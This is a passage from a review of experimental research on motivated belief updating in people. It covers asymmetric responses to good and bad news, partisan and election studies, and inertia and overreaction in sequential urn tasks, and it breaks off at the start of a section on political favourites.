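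People in the secret group still responded to bad news, despite the slope of 0.08. Their fitted line has a starting value of 0.32 ranks, so on average bad news lowered their expected rank by about a third of a place, however strong it was. For news that should move someone by half a rank, the four fitted lines predict a movement of between 0.35 and 0.38 ranks, whether the news is good or bad and whether or not the truth will come out. The lines separate only when the news is stronger. For bad news that should lower someone's expected rank by a full place, the predicted drop is 0.39 ranks in the secret group and 0.68 in the other. This resembles Eil and Rao's result, in which people lowered their estimates after bad news without regard to its strength.

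Each slope is estimated from only 50 people. The difference between the groups' responses to bad news is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the difference between the two asymmetries is about 1.8 standard errors. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran the analysis and reproduced every result. When they left out people who made a basic error in updating, several of the main estimates were no longer significant, perhaps because the sample shrank. In some conditions, the remaining participants overreacted to the news instead of underreacting.

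Drobner also sorted earlier studies by whether participants could expect to learn the truth. In 15 psychology and neuroscience studies, people judged events in their own future, which no experimenter could reveal, and 14 of these studies found that people gave more weight to good news. The eight economics studies gave mixed results, and seven of them didn't tell participants whether they would learn their rank. The eighth, Coutts's experiment, fits Drobner's account, but the account can't explain why the other seven disagree with each other.

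People also seem to update more optimistically when a test matters more to them. Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, found this by varying how relevant to the self a task seemed. Because the task itself stayed the same, this is better evidence that wishes affect updating than a comparison between IQ tests and dice.

### Unclear, repeated and forgotten feedback

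Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) gave people feedback about themselves whose accuracy was known, uncertain with stated probabilities, or ambiguous. According to Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), the asymmetry between good and bad news was strongest when the accuracy was known and absent when it was ambiguous. Möbius and colleagues, who stated the reliability of every signal in their own experiment, had suggested the opposite, that people may be freest to flatter themselves when the evidence is ambiguous. People who can't tell how far to trust a signal may give it so little weight that any bias is small, although that is only a guess.

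Despite this result, people may still read unclear feedback wishfully in other ways. In *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2020), people who could choose how they got feedback about their rank on an IQ test chose formats that made bad news less conspicuous, then updated their beliefs less when it came. They did not update this way when the feedback was about a random number.

A repeated report should count as new evidence only if it comes from a separate source, so people can also favour good news when they judge whether two identical reports share a source. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) found that people were generally too slow to suspect a single source, and slower still when the reports flattered them. But as Qiao notes, this did not lead to a significant asymmetry in their final beliefs about their test performance.

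In all these experiments, people report their beliefs within minutes of the signal, but Zimmermann (2020) measured beliefs again a month later. In Drobner's summary, people at first took in good and bad feedback about equally, and became optimistic only over time, as they found ways to suppress the bad. By then, the negative feedback had little remaining effect on their beliefs, while the positive feedback still influenced them. An experimenter who measured only the first response would have concluded that these people were unbiased. The evidence a person relies on may also no longer match the evidence they received.

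### The dispute over life risks

The 14 optimistic studies in Drobner's count use a different method, and critics have argued that this method creates the result. Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their chance of suffering misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery, told them the average risk for people like them, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

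Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that unbiased people could produce this pattern. One difficulty is deciding what counts as good news. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of some illness is 30% and puts her own risk at 20% because she lives healthily. She then learns that the average is 25%, which is good news because the illness is rarer than she thought. If she still considers herself healthier than average to the same degree, her estimate of her own risk should fall from 20% to about 16% by Bayes' rule.

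A researcher who instead compares the 25% with the participant's 20% estimate of her own risk will classify the figure as bad news and record that the participant moved 4 points the wrong way. The opposite mistake occurs with people who rate their own risk above average. But most people rate their own risk below average, so the mistakes will more often shrink the apparent response to bad news.

A second difficulty is that equally large surprises about the average risk do not call for equal changes in a person's estimate of their own risk. Suppose a man thinks the average risk is 20% and his own is 40%. Under Bayes' rule, his estimate of his own risk should fall by 17 points if he learns that the average is 10%, but rise by only 13 if he learns that it is 30%. He will seem to prefer good news even though he is following the rule exactly. Someone who believes they are safer than average should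 instead change their estimate more after bad news.

Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained when they applied their critics' form of analysis to their own data. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, built both corrections into a new experiment. They asked 27 people about 80 misfortunes, including cancer and car theft. For each, participants estimated the average risk and their own, saw a figure for the average, and estimated their own risk again. Without telling participants, the researchers made up the figures so that chance decided which misfortunes brought good news. They classified the news as good or bad by comparing the figure with the participant's estimate of the average.

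| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in own risk | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Change under Bayes' rule | 11.0 points | 12.0 points |

People moved about a third less than a Bayesian would after good news, and nearly half less after bad. A Bayesian would have moved slightly more after bad news than after good, so the raw difference of 1 point understates the asymmetry. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also fitted models to each person's answers, and a Bayesian model with a tilt towards good news predicted them better than one without. A simpler learning model, in which people move a fixed share of the way towards the new figure, did better still, and it also needed a larger share for good news.

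Every event on their list was a misfortune, so good news always meant a lower number, and a participant who was merely reluctant to raise an estimate would have looked like an optimist. Drobner reports that Marks and Baines (2017) found the same asymmetry for pleasant events, where good news means a higher number. This counts against a simple preference for low numbers. Drobner also cites work by Korn and colleagues (2014), in which the asymmetry disappeared among clinically depressed people. That looks like a sign of motivation, but depressed people may also rate themselves as more at risk than others do, which alone would change the measured asymmetry under the original way of classifying news.

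Burton and colleagues (2022) ran the task with neutral life events, which people have no particular reason to hope for or fear. They still found lopsided updating, which wishes can't explain, though the pattern varied between samples and methods of analysis. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux had no neutral events to compare with, so part of the gap they found could come from the task.

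## Does the protection follow what people want or what they expect?

Most people who judged themselves in these experiments hoped for what they expected, so it is hard to tell whether the hope or the expectation made them resist bad news. Studies of politics often have the same problem. Trucharte (2025), for example, showed Spanish voters public statements by politicians who later acted differently, followed by information that excused the inconsistency. Voters saw larger contradictions in statements from the other side's politicians. But a left-wing voter may want a right-wing politician to look inconsistent, expect it, or both, and a single score for political orientation doesn't distinguish these.

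To separate the effects of what people want and what they expect, researchers need people who hope for one answer and expect the other, because otherwise motivated reasoning and confirmation bias favour the same answer.

### Voters who expected to lose

Before the 2016 US presidential election, many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to. This let Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separate what people wanted from what they expected. They recruited 900 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and asked whom they wanted to win. Participants also set a slider between the two names to show who they thought would win and how sure they were. The researchers turned away anyone who wanted neither candidate or left the slider exactly in the middle, and balanced the sample so that about half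 wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. After exclusions for inattention, careless or dishonest answers and extreme scores, 811 people remained. In this study, the favoured candidate is a politician, and can be either the one a person wants to win or the one they expect to.

| | Wanted Trump | Wanted Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Trump | 127 | 91 |
| Expected Clinton | 314 | 279 |

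Each participant then filled in an unrelated questionnaire and read a short passage about national polls, with a bar graph. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a passage that pointed to a Clinton win or one that pointed to a Trump win. Real polls were close enough to make either version credible. Participants then set the slider again, and the researchers measured how far it had moved towards the candidate favoured in the passage.

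People changed their beliefs more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They also changed them more when the polls contradicted their expectation, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. But many participants had started out certain or nearly certain, which left them little or no room to move further in that direction on the slider. Tappin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the 370 people who had started within 25 points of the middle. The median movement was 3.1 points after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones. It was 2.0 points after polls that contradicted expectations and 1.8 after polls that confirmed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

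The limited slider also explains why Trump supporters at first looked more biased than Clinton supporters. More of Clinton's supporters were already sure she would win, so good news could not move them any higher on the slider. Once the researchers dropped the most confident people, the two sides showed a similar bias.

Tappin and colleagues also looked at the 189 least confident participants. Because this group was so small, they used its averages to simulate 2,000 scores, and again found an effect of desire and almost none of expectation. The simulation adds little, since the simulated scores contain no more information about voters than the 189 real ones.

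A more serious weakness is that every participant read a poll. People who become slightly more hopeful each time they are asked would look like asymmetric updaters even if they ignored the polls. Careless use of the slider could have a similar effect. If most supporters lean towards their own candidate, someone who accidentally sets the slider on the other side will tend to move back on the second answer, whatever they have read. A group that answered twice without reading any polls would have shown how much of the effect came from such shifts.

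We also can't calculate how far a passage about polls should move an opinion. A Trump supporter who thought that pollsters undercounted Trump voters had a reason to update less, which can look the same as wishful thinking. But the experiment does show that expectation alone doesn't explain the pattern, because people who expected the same winner responded differently depending on whom they wanted to win.

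An election suits this test because few people want their own candidate to lose. In other settings, it can be hard to tell what counts as good news. In a study of climate change by Sunstein and colleagues, which Tappin and colleagues discuss, people who firmly believed in man-made warming changed their estimates more after hearing that temperatures would rise faster than expected. This looks like confirmation bias, since faster warming is bad news, but an activist who has spent years warning people about it may feel vindicated and so welcome the news.

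### Paying for a wish

Voters choose whom to support, so people with different wishes may differ in other ways. An experimenter can avoid this by randomly choosing who will be paid more if a particular answer is true.

*Belief updating* reviews the results, which are mixed. Mayraz found that people's beliefs leaned towards the more desirable outcome, but his experiment gives no way to calculate what a Bayesian would have believed. Charness and Dave (2017) found stronger responses to good news than to bad. They also found that people favoured signals that agreed with their prior, so a person who expects the better-paid outcome will favour good news for that reason too. Gotthard-Real (2017) and Barron found no asymmetry.

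Barron's experiment with the £10 and 10 pence urns gives the most precise evidence. Its 222 participants, in London and Berlin, each played five rounds and saw five balls per round. Each ball had a 5/8 chance of pointing to the correct urn, so one ball was worth 0.51 in log odds, about half as much as one test score in the hiring experiment.

Participants also earned money for accurate reports, which gave cautious people a reason to hedge. Someone hoping for the £10 urn could understate its probability, so that they would still collect a good accuracy payment if the 10 pence urn came up. This hedging could hide wishful thinking. Barron measured it by asking each person for the probability of 20 events with known chances, such as a computer picking a number between 1 and 75, under the same payment rules. He then used each person's errors on these questions to correct their other reports. As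 a further check, one of the £10 groups saw the two payments added together, which made the opportunity to hedge easier to notice, and the other saw only the accuracy payment. The groups' reports differed before the correction and were similar after it.

These are the weights participants gave to the balls, where a Bayesian's would be 1:

| Group | Balls for the first urn | Balls for the second urn |
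|---|---|---|
| Both urns paid 10 pence | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| First urn paid £10, payments shown together | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| First urn paid £10, accuracy payment shown alone | 1.14 | 1.11 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and the group with nothing at stake had a gap about as large as the others. People varied a lot in how strongly they reacted to balls in general, but for most of them the difference between the two weights was close to zero, so the averages were not the result of optimists and pessimists cancelling out.

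Barron's experiment would probably have missed a bias of the size found in two other studies. Barron calculated that each group had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.22 to 0.27 between the two weights, depending on the group and the method. For the two £10 groups combined, the detectable gap was 0.20. With a gap that size, someone starting at even odds would move about 2.5 percentage points less after a bad ball than after a good one. The students in Möbius and colleagues' study had a gap of only 0.07 when they judged their own intelligence, and the protection in the hiring experiment also works out at about 0.07.

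The estimate is more informative than the power calculation, however. In the two £10 groups combined, the weight on bad news was 0.06 higher than the weight on good news, with a standard error of 0.07. These results are hard to reconcile with an advantage for good news of much more than 0.08, but they are barely compatible with the small bias that Möbius and colleagues found.

Barron's result can be reconciled with Mayraz's in another way. In Mayraz's model, a wish distorts a person's prior, not their response to evidence. Barron gave his participants their priors as exact numbers, so a wish could not distort those priors.

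### News that should teach nothing

Outside the laboratory, people bring their own priors, and information that clashes with their wishes usually clashes with those priors too. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that crime has fallen, then hears that it has risen from a source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. She should conclude that there is only a 10% chance that the source is always right. If she is also a Democrat who wants crime to have fallen under a Democratic president, her distrust will look like wishful thinking. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that many studies of political reasoning mistake the effect of priors for the effect of wishes in this way. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) summarise the argument that people may rationally discard a claim far from their prior when they are unsure of its reliability.

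Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids the problem by tailoring the news to each person's prior. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Participants entered the median of their beliefs, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and earned more for accuracy. They then read either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that the source was True News, and again earned more for accuracy.

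Suppose a participant guesses 50 and reads that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. The participant assigns each case a probability of one half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message provides no evidence about which source sent it. The same is true of a message that the answer is less.

A likelihood ratio of 1 is zero in log odds, and it stays zero whatever weight a person gives it. People who update too little, neglect their priors or overweight confirming signals should therefore trust the "greater than" and "less than" messages equally. But someone who wants the murder rate to have gone up may find "greater than" more believable.

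In June 2018, Thaler ran the experiment with about 1,000 Americans, and the main results come from the 897 who preferred one party to the other. They answered questions on nine political subjects, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination in hiring. On average, they thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one favouring the other party (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine subjects and larger among stronger partisans. A replication a year later confirmed the results.

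Thaler used neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, as a baseline. Participants trusted messages that favoured their party 3.7 points more than messages about neutral questions, and messages that favoured the other party 4.8 points less, so they both inflated good news and discounted bad news.

People did the same with news about themselves. After guessing how they had scored compared with 100 earlier participants, they put more trust in a message saying they had done better than they guessed than in one saying they had done worse. However, Thaler reports from a separate paper that only men did this systematically, while women were Bayesian on average.

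Half of the participants also gave a second guess after reading the message. They were more likely to move towards messages that favoured their party, but this difference almost vanished once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted the source. Political wishes seem to have changed factual beliefs by changing which sources people trusted. The second guesses also tended to move away from the average guess of the whole sample, so news that contained no information left people further apart.

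The method depends on the first guess being a true median. If a Republican types a murder rate lower than the one they would settle on after more thought, a message that the answer is higher deserves some extra trust. Thaler acknowledges that a systematic error like this could produce his results without any wishful thinking. He found that people spent just under 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome news, which makes it less likely that they thought longer about welcome news but doesn't rule it out. The results held for people whose guess lay exactly halfway between their own upper and lower bounds, so confusing a median with an average doesn't explain them. A belief that Fake News sent messages at random doesn't explain them either, because the two messages would still deserve equal trust.

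Lilley and Wheaton instead compared how people respond to evidence with how they say they would respond. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on political issues, asking each person to guess a relevant fact, such as how many of the last 20 years were among the hottest on record. One group then simply gave their opinion on the issue. A second group first learned the true figure, which was 19. A third group said what their opinion would be if the figure were 19, without learning whether it was. The third group said the figure would change their minds, but the opinions of the second group, who had learned it, were indistinguishable from those of the first. The gap between predicted and actual opinions came mostly from facts that didn't suit a person's politics.

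This is good evidence that people overestimate their own open-mindedness, but weaker evidence that their wishes drive the protection. People who are told that a figure is true may have reason to question it, which they don't have when they are only asked to suppose it is true. The unwelcome facts were also more surprising. Republicans underestimated the number of hot years by much more than Democrats did, so they had more reason to doubt the answer.

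### Measuring both at once

Liu (2024), in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, a doctoral dissertation, puts wish and expectation into one equation. The starting point is Bayes' rule, and the model then multiplies the odds by a factor that grows both with how likely a person already thinks an answer is and with how much they want it to be true. In log odds, this gives:

new belief = a × old belief + b × signal + c × (lead in probability) + d × (wish)

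The lead in probability is the old probability of one answer minus that of the other, so it is 0.5 for someone who is 75% sure of the first. The wish is 1 if the person wants the answer to be true, −1 if they want it to be false, and 0 if they don't mind. For a Bayesian, a and b are 1, and c and d are 0. The coefficient c measures how much expectation biases the update, and d measures how much the wish does.

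To estimate these numbers, Liu asked 183 students at the University of Maryland eight questions. Four were political, such as whether US unemployment under Trump in 2017 was at least 5%, and Liu inferred the students' wishes from the party they supported. The other four were about things the students were unlikely to care about, such as the capacity of an arena in Sydney. For each question, students stated a belief and then revised it after each of six messages, which were right 70% of the time.

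| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Bayesian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on old belief (a) | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Weight on signal (b) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Pull of expectation (c) | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Pull of wish (d) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

Liu concludes that students were biased towards both what they wanted and what they expected, though the evidence for the first bias was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The two biases did not interact, so students' expectations neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of their wishes.

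Most of the large pull of expectation offsets the low weight on the old belief. For a student who is 75% sure, Bayes' rule carries forward 1.10 in log odds from the old belief, while Liu's estimates carry forward 0.54 × 1.10 plus 1.08 × 0.5, which is 1.14. The two figures are 0.41 and 0.44 for a student who is 60% sure, and 2.20 and 2.06 for one who is 90% sure. Together, the two terms treat the prior almost as Bayes' rule does, except that very confident students drift back towards the middle. Liu reports that a regression of Grether's type also finds confirmation bias, so students may still have given too little weight to contrary messages. But the large value of c doesn't show this, and the model assumes that expectation pulls equally hard after confirming and disconfirming signals.

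The effect of a wish was 0.05 in log odds per message, or a little over 1 percentage point for someone near 50%. It was 0.01 in the first four rounds and 0.09 in the last four, when students were answering much faster. Liu suggests that people may rely more on sentiment when they think less. This is reasonable, but the difference between the two halves is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

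### When a wish adds something

These experiments used different scales, so the last column of the table roughly converts their results to log odds. It shows how much further people moved after good news than after equally strong bad news. The figure for the election study is based on the medians of the 370 less confident voters.

| Experiment | What people wanted | Could they judge the evidence for themselves? | Good news minus bad news |
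|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief updating* | £10 | No, accuracy stated | −0.03 |
| Liu | Facts that suit their party | No, accuracy stated | 0.10 |
| Tappin and colleagues | Their candidate to win | Yes | About 0.1 |
| Thaler | Facts that suit their party | Yes | 0.37 |

Barron and Liu both told people how accurate each signal was, but Liu's students cared about their party and Barron's participants only about money. The difference between their results is about two standard errors, which suggests that a political wish affects updating more than a modest payment does. Even a prize of $80 made no difference in Coutts's experiment.

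Liu and Thaler used similar wishes and similar questions, but the gap was more than three times as large in Thaler's study, where participants had to decide for themselves whether a source was honest. Thaler's messages also contained no information, so there was no evidence to offset a wish. A wish may therefore matter most when people can express it as an opinion about the source. Wishes must also affect people in other ways, because Möbius and colleagues found a gap of about 0.08 among students who knew exactly how accurate their feedback was, and Hu and Papadokonstantaki found the strongest asymmetry when accuracy was known. None of these experiments varied both the kind of wish and the freedom to judge the source.

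Comparing how people treat good and bad evidence may also help to tell a wish from an expectation. In the hiring experiment, evaluators protected favoured candidates after bad scores but gave them no extra credit for good ones. Thaler's participants trusted welcome news more than neutral news and unwelcome news less. The tasks are too different to support a firm rule, but a judge who exaggerates a favourite's successes as well as excusing its failures probably wants it to succeed, and doesn't just expect it to.

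## How do people treat contrary evidence when they want neither answer to be true?

To tell whether a wish makes people slow to accept bad news, researchers need to know how slowly people accept contrary evidence when they don't care which answer is true. Tasks like Edwards's, with chips drawn from one of two bags, can show this because volunteers have no reason to hope for either bag. In these tasks, the favoured candidate is just the answer a person currently thinks more likely.

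### The inertia effect

In 1967, Pitz, Downing and Reinhold asked people to judge which of two sources a series of items had come from, and to revise their probability after each item. People gave too little weight to items that went against the answer they currently thought more likely. For example, suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and the other 70% blue. After two red chips, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that they came from the mostly red bag. If the third chip is blue, it cancels one of the red ones, and the chance should fall to 70%. Psychologists call this reluctance to lower one's confidence the inertia effect. It resembles motivated updating, although the participants had no reason to want either answer to be true.

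The effect seems to depend on seeing the evidence one piece at a time. Pitz (1967), in *Sample size, likelihood, and confidence in a decision*, asked people to decide after 3, 9 or 19 items whose combined strength was the same. With the 70% bags, for example, three red chips and no blue ones are as informative as 11 red and eight blue, because only the difference counts. People were less confident when they had more items, perhaps because 11 against eight looks like a close contest. Studies in which people revised their confidence after each item had found the reverse, that confidence was higher with more items. Inertia would produce this result, since someone who discounts each blue chip as it arrives will end up too sure of the red bag.

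Pitz, Downing and Reinhold suggested two explanations. The first, commitment, is that people who have given an answer feel bound to it. The second, expectancy, is that people know even a mostly red bag contains some blue chips, so an occasional blue one doesn't seem like a reason to change their minds. It is still evidence against the mostly red bag, though, because a blue chip is more than twice as likely to come from the other bag.

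The commitment and expectancy explanations can make opposite predictions about timing. If people feel more bound to an answer each time they repeat it, they should resist a contrary chip more when it comes late. If a long run of red leads them to expect more red, a late blue chip should surprise them and lower their confidence more. In 1971, Grabitz compared reactions to a first contrary signal at different points in a sequence, and the results supported commitment. But this test assumes that a run of red makes people expect more red. Someone who thinks a blue chip is overdue would expect it more as the run went on, so expectancy could also predict strong inertia late in a sequence.

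### Sticking with a choice, or not answering

A more direct test of commitment is to compare people's own choices with choices made for them. Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016), in *Inertia and Decision Making*, did this with 45 students in Cologne. Two urns held six balls each. One urn contained four black balls and the other two, but the students didn't know which was which. They drew a ball from one urn, put it back, and then chose an urn for a second draw, earning 18 cents for each black ball. A black ball on the first draw made it two-thirds likely that they had the better urn, so they should have stayed with it. After a white ball they should have switched. Each student played 60 rounds, and in half of them the experimenter dictated the first urn.

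| Who chose the first urn | Errors when staying was right | Errors when switching was right |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 9% | 24% |
| Experimenter | 12% | 21% |

Students found it harder to abandon an urn than to stay with it, even when they hadn't picked it. The gap was 15 points after their own choices and 10 after the experimenter's, which is the direction commitment predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Response times are better evidence for commitment, because students took longer to answer when they should have switched, but only after their own choices. Students who said they valued consistency also repeated their choices more. Commitment may therefore strengthen inertia, but people can show inertia without it. However, the errors don't measure how far beliefs moved, and a habit of pressing the same key twice would also produce some of them.

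People may also leave their answers unchanged because updating takes effort. In *Belief adjustment*, Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2021) showed 245 students eight balls from one of two urns. After each ball, the researchers asked how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. Students changed their answer only about half the time, and when they did, they moved by about 80% of what Bayes' rule prescribes. Many needed a lot of evidence before they moved at all, as some voters seem to when bad news mounts about a politician they like.

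In another version, Henckel and colleagues let students count the ones in a grid of zeros and ones instead of thinking about the urns. Counting earned them nothing, but these students changed their answers less often, and by less when they did, so distraction can make someone seem attached to an answer.

### When a signal breaks a streak

In *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?*, Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) found that people were least stubborn after a long run of signals in one direction. If commitment grew with every repeated answer, they should have been most stubborn then. The participants watched the price of an imaginary asset rise or fall in each of six rounds. A good asset's price rose 70% of the time, and a bad asset's price fell 70% of the time. After each round, participants gave the probability that the asset was good. They didn't own the asset, and they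 earned 25 cents for every estimate within 5 points of the correct one. In each series, five changes went one way and one went the other, and the computer varied when the odd one came.

A rise and an equally strong fall cancel, so a person who sees three rises and then a fall should return to the belief they held after two rises. This test works even if the person's starting belief is wrong, and it avoids the problem with percentage points because returning to an earlier belief means the same thing on any scale.

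| Change in belief, in percentage points | Rises, then a fall | Falls, then a rise |
|---|---|---|
| After the last signal of the streak | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| After the signal that broke it | 13.7 | 14.3 |

Kieren and colleagues describe the reaction to the streak-breaking signal as about four times too strong, but they are comparing it with participants' unusually small response to the signal before. Bayes' rule prescribes a movement of about 7.7 points for each signal in the first column. Participants therefore moved about 1.8 times the prescribed distance after the contrary signal and about 0.4 times that distance after the last confirming one.

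The overreaction was mostly temporary. When the next signal agreed with the original streak, participants in the first column regained 12.1 of the 15.6 points they had lost, as estimated in this analysis. The overreaction also required a streak of at least two signals. When the signals alternated from the start, participants judging a bad asset updated almost perfectly, and those judging a good asset underreacted to the contrary signal. Kieren and colleagues connect that underreaction to Eil and Rao's finding that people respond more reliably to good news. If they are right, rising prices and words like "good" may have created a slight preference even for an asset that nobody owned.

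The overreaction persisted when participants could see the future price changes in advance, so it probably doesn't come from a belief in trends or reversals that led them to read a change of direction as a sign of what would happen next. Response times suggest instead that participants may have stopped paying much attention once their belief seemed good enough, then given too much weight to the signal that made them look again. They answered faster and faster as a streak continued, then slowed down for the signal that broke it, especially after a long streak.

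Kieren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the share prices of more than 1,400 American firms between 2009 and 2020. Prices responded more strongly to an earnings surprise when it went in the opposite direction from the firm's previous one. Investors have something at stake, though, so this isn't a neutral comparison.

People who overreact to a broken streak are doing the opposite of protecting a favourite. Taken alone, this result suggests that a first failure does the most damage to a favourite with an unblemished record. But it is in tension with the inertia effect and with Coutts's experiment, where students gave a signal that contradicted the first two less than 60% of its proper weight.

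### The same belief with a different history

Sarnoff's experiment suggests how both findings could be right. The four signals were cards from a deck that was either mostly blue or mostly orange. Earlier cards stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Each card pointed to the correct deck 60% of the time in one group and 80% of the time in another. Sarnoff showed the same person three cards of one colour and one of the other in different orders, which should make no difference under Bayes' rule.

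In the 60% group, the average answer was about 10 points lower when the odd card came last than when it came second or third. But about 70% of the group showed no effect of order, while the other 30% (14 of 47 people) gave answers 38 points lower when the odd card came last. The 80% group divided similarly, with 11 of 48 people overreacting. Across both groups and the different sequence lengths, the overreaction ranged from 25 to 57 points.

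After three blue cards and one orange one, people who overreacted often wrongly said that the orange deck was more likely. If another blue card followed a contrary one, their answers returned to within a few points of the correct answer. The same people tended to overreact in sequences of both lengths, so the mistake seems to be a habit rather than an occasional lapse.

A minority like this could account for the average reaction that Kieren and colleagues found. If 70% of their participants had moved by the correct 7.7 points after a broken streak, the others would have needed to move by an average of 28 points to produce the overall average of 13.7. If so, samples with fewer overreactors could show inertia on average. Kieren and colleagues don't report their results in a way that tests this.

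Sarnoff's one-shot tasks test what economists call prior sufficiency, the principle that the current belief contains everything from the past that matters for the next update. Under this principle, a manager who is equally sure of a long-standing employee and of a new hire with a good reference should lose the same amount of confidence in each after the same failure.

After the sequences, participants did the one-shot tasks, with priors between 50% and 95%. Sarnoff matched each answer in a sequence to the same person's one-shot answer for the same prior and card. If prior sufficiency holds, the two answers should be equal, whatever rule the person uses to update.

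Both the majority and the overreactors answered differently when they saw the cards in sequence than in the matching one-shot problem. In the 60% group, after three blue cards and an orange one, the majority were 13 points more confident in the blue deck than in the one-shot problem. They gave the contrary card less weight because they had seen the earlier cards themselves. The overreactors were 19 points less confident in the sequence, so their overreaction depended on the sequence too.

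The majority treated the blue deck as the manager might treat the long-standing employee, forgiving a failure that would have counted for more against the newcomer. Their answers in the sequence were close to correct, though this behaviour could easily pass for protection. Across all the sequences with three cards one way and one the other, the average answer in the 60% group was 68.7%, and Bayes' rule gives 69%. Without the overreactors, the average would have been perhaps 4 points higher, so most people were only slightly too confident. Their one-shot reaction to contrary evidence seems to have been the larger mistake. A study that used one-shot reactions as its neutral comparison would wrongly conclude that people protect an answer they have built up gradually.

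Confidence also depends on how many signals a person has seen. Two blue cards and one orange card are exactly as strong evidence as one blue card, but participants were 4 to 10 points more confident when they reached the same balance of evidence later in the sequence. This difference remained after Sarnoff used the one-shot answers to control for their current belief. It suggests that people judge the whole set of cards in front of them instead of adjusting their last answer. This fits the old finding that people become more confident when they see more evidence of the same total strength, one piece at a time.

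To check whether participants had just found the one-shot problems strange, Sarnoff gave other participants full sequences that began with a 60% prior in favour of one deck. In the 60% group, that prior is equivalent to seeing one card. People who had seen that first card, and correctly answered 60%, were between 4 and 9 points more confident by the end than people who had received the 60% as a prior. So people seem to give more weight to evidence they watch arrive than to the same evidence in summary form. The gap disappeared in sequences where the two colours ended up balanced.

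Experiments on how wishes affect belief updating therefore need a neutral comparison in which people formed the belief in the same way, as well as holding it with the same confidence. The robot in Möbius and colleagues' study matched each student's confidence and signals, but students had formed their opinion of themselves over years and were given the robot's chance as a number. Given Sarnoff's results, that difference alone could make them slower to accept contrary news about themselves.

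### Weak signals and strong ones

The strength of a signal also affects whether people seem to protect an answer. The experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, in which people moved too far after weak signals and not far enough after strong ones, gives a formula for this. If S is the true strength of a signal in log odds, people act on average as if its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. The power below 1 flattens differences between signals. For someone who starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

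| How often the signal is right (and the correct belief) | Average belief | Weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

Augenblick and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it should count. People therefore treat all news as closer to medium strength than it is. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger among people who had less practice at the task, whose answers varied more, or who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning. A second experiment, with starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50%, gave similar results.

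The published version of the research adds a test without stated probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. A basket is weak evidence about the result early in a game and strong evidence near the end of a close one. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth.

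A few weak signals can therefore outweigh a strong one when they shouldn't. Suppose a manager gives an applicant a 50% chance of being suitable, then hears five small compliments, each right 55% of the time. The applicant then fails a test that is right 75% of the time. Bayes' rule puts the chance at 48%, but applying the formula to each signal gives 59%, so the manager seems to have discounted the failed test. With five small complaints and one passed test, the formula gives 41%, which looks like bias against the applicant. The real distortion is probably smaller, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react too little to the number of signals they receive.

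Signal strength can't explain the overreaction to a broken streak. The formula implies that people slightly underreact to a signal that is right 70% of the time, wherever it comes in a sequence. But when such a signal broke a streak in the asset experiment, participants updated their beliefs nearly twice as much as they should have.

People may not overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones in every setting, either. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people guess from experience how much a piece of evidence should change their minds, then adjust that guess only for the features of the situation they notice. Someone who overlooks one feature will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but someone who overlooks several may overreact to both. Their experiments support this model. So a researcher can't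 assume that people in a new setting will switch from overreaction to underreaction at 64%, and has to measure how they treat signals of each strength when they have no favourite.

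## How much bad news does it take to lower a favourite's standing?

In this section, the favoured candidate is a politician or policy that a person already likes. People without a favourite usually move in the direction of the evidence, even if too little or too far. Some political scientists think that people with a favourite can instead like a politician more after learning something bad about them.

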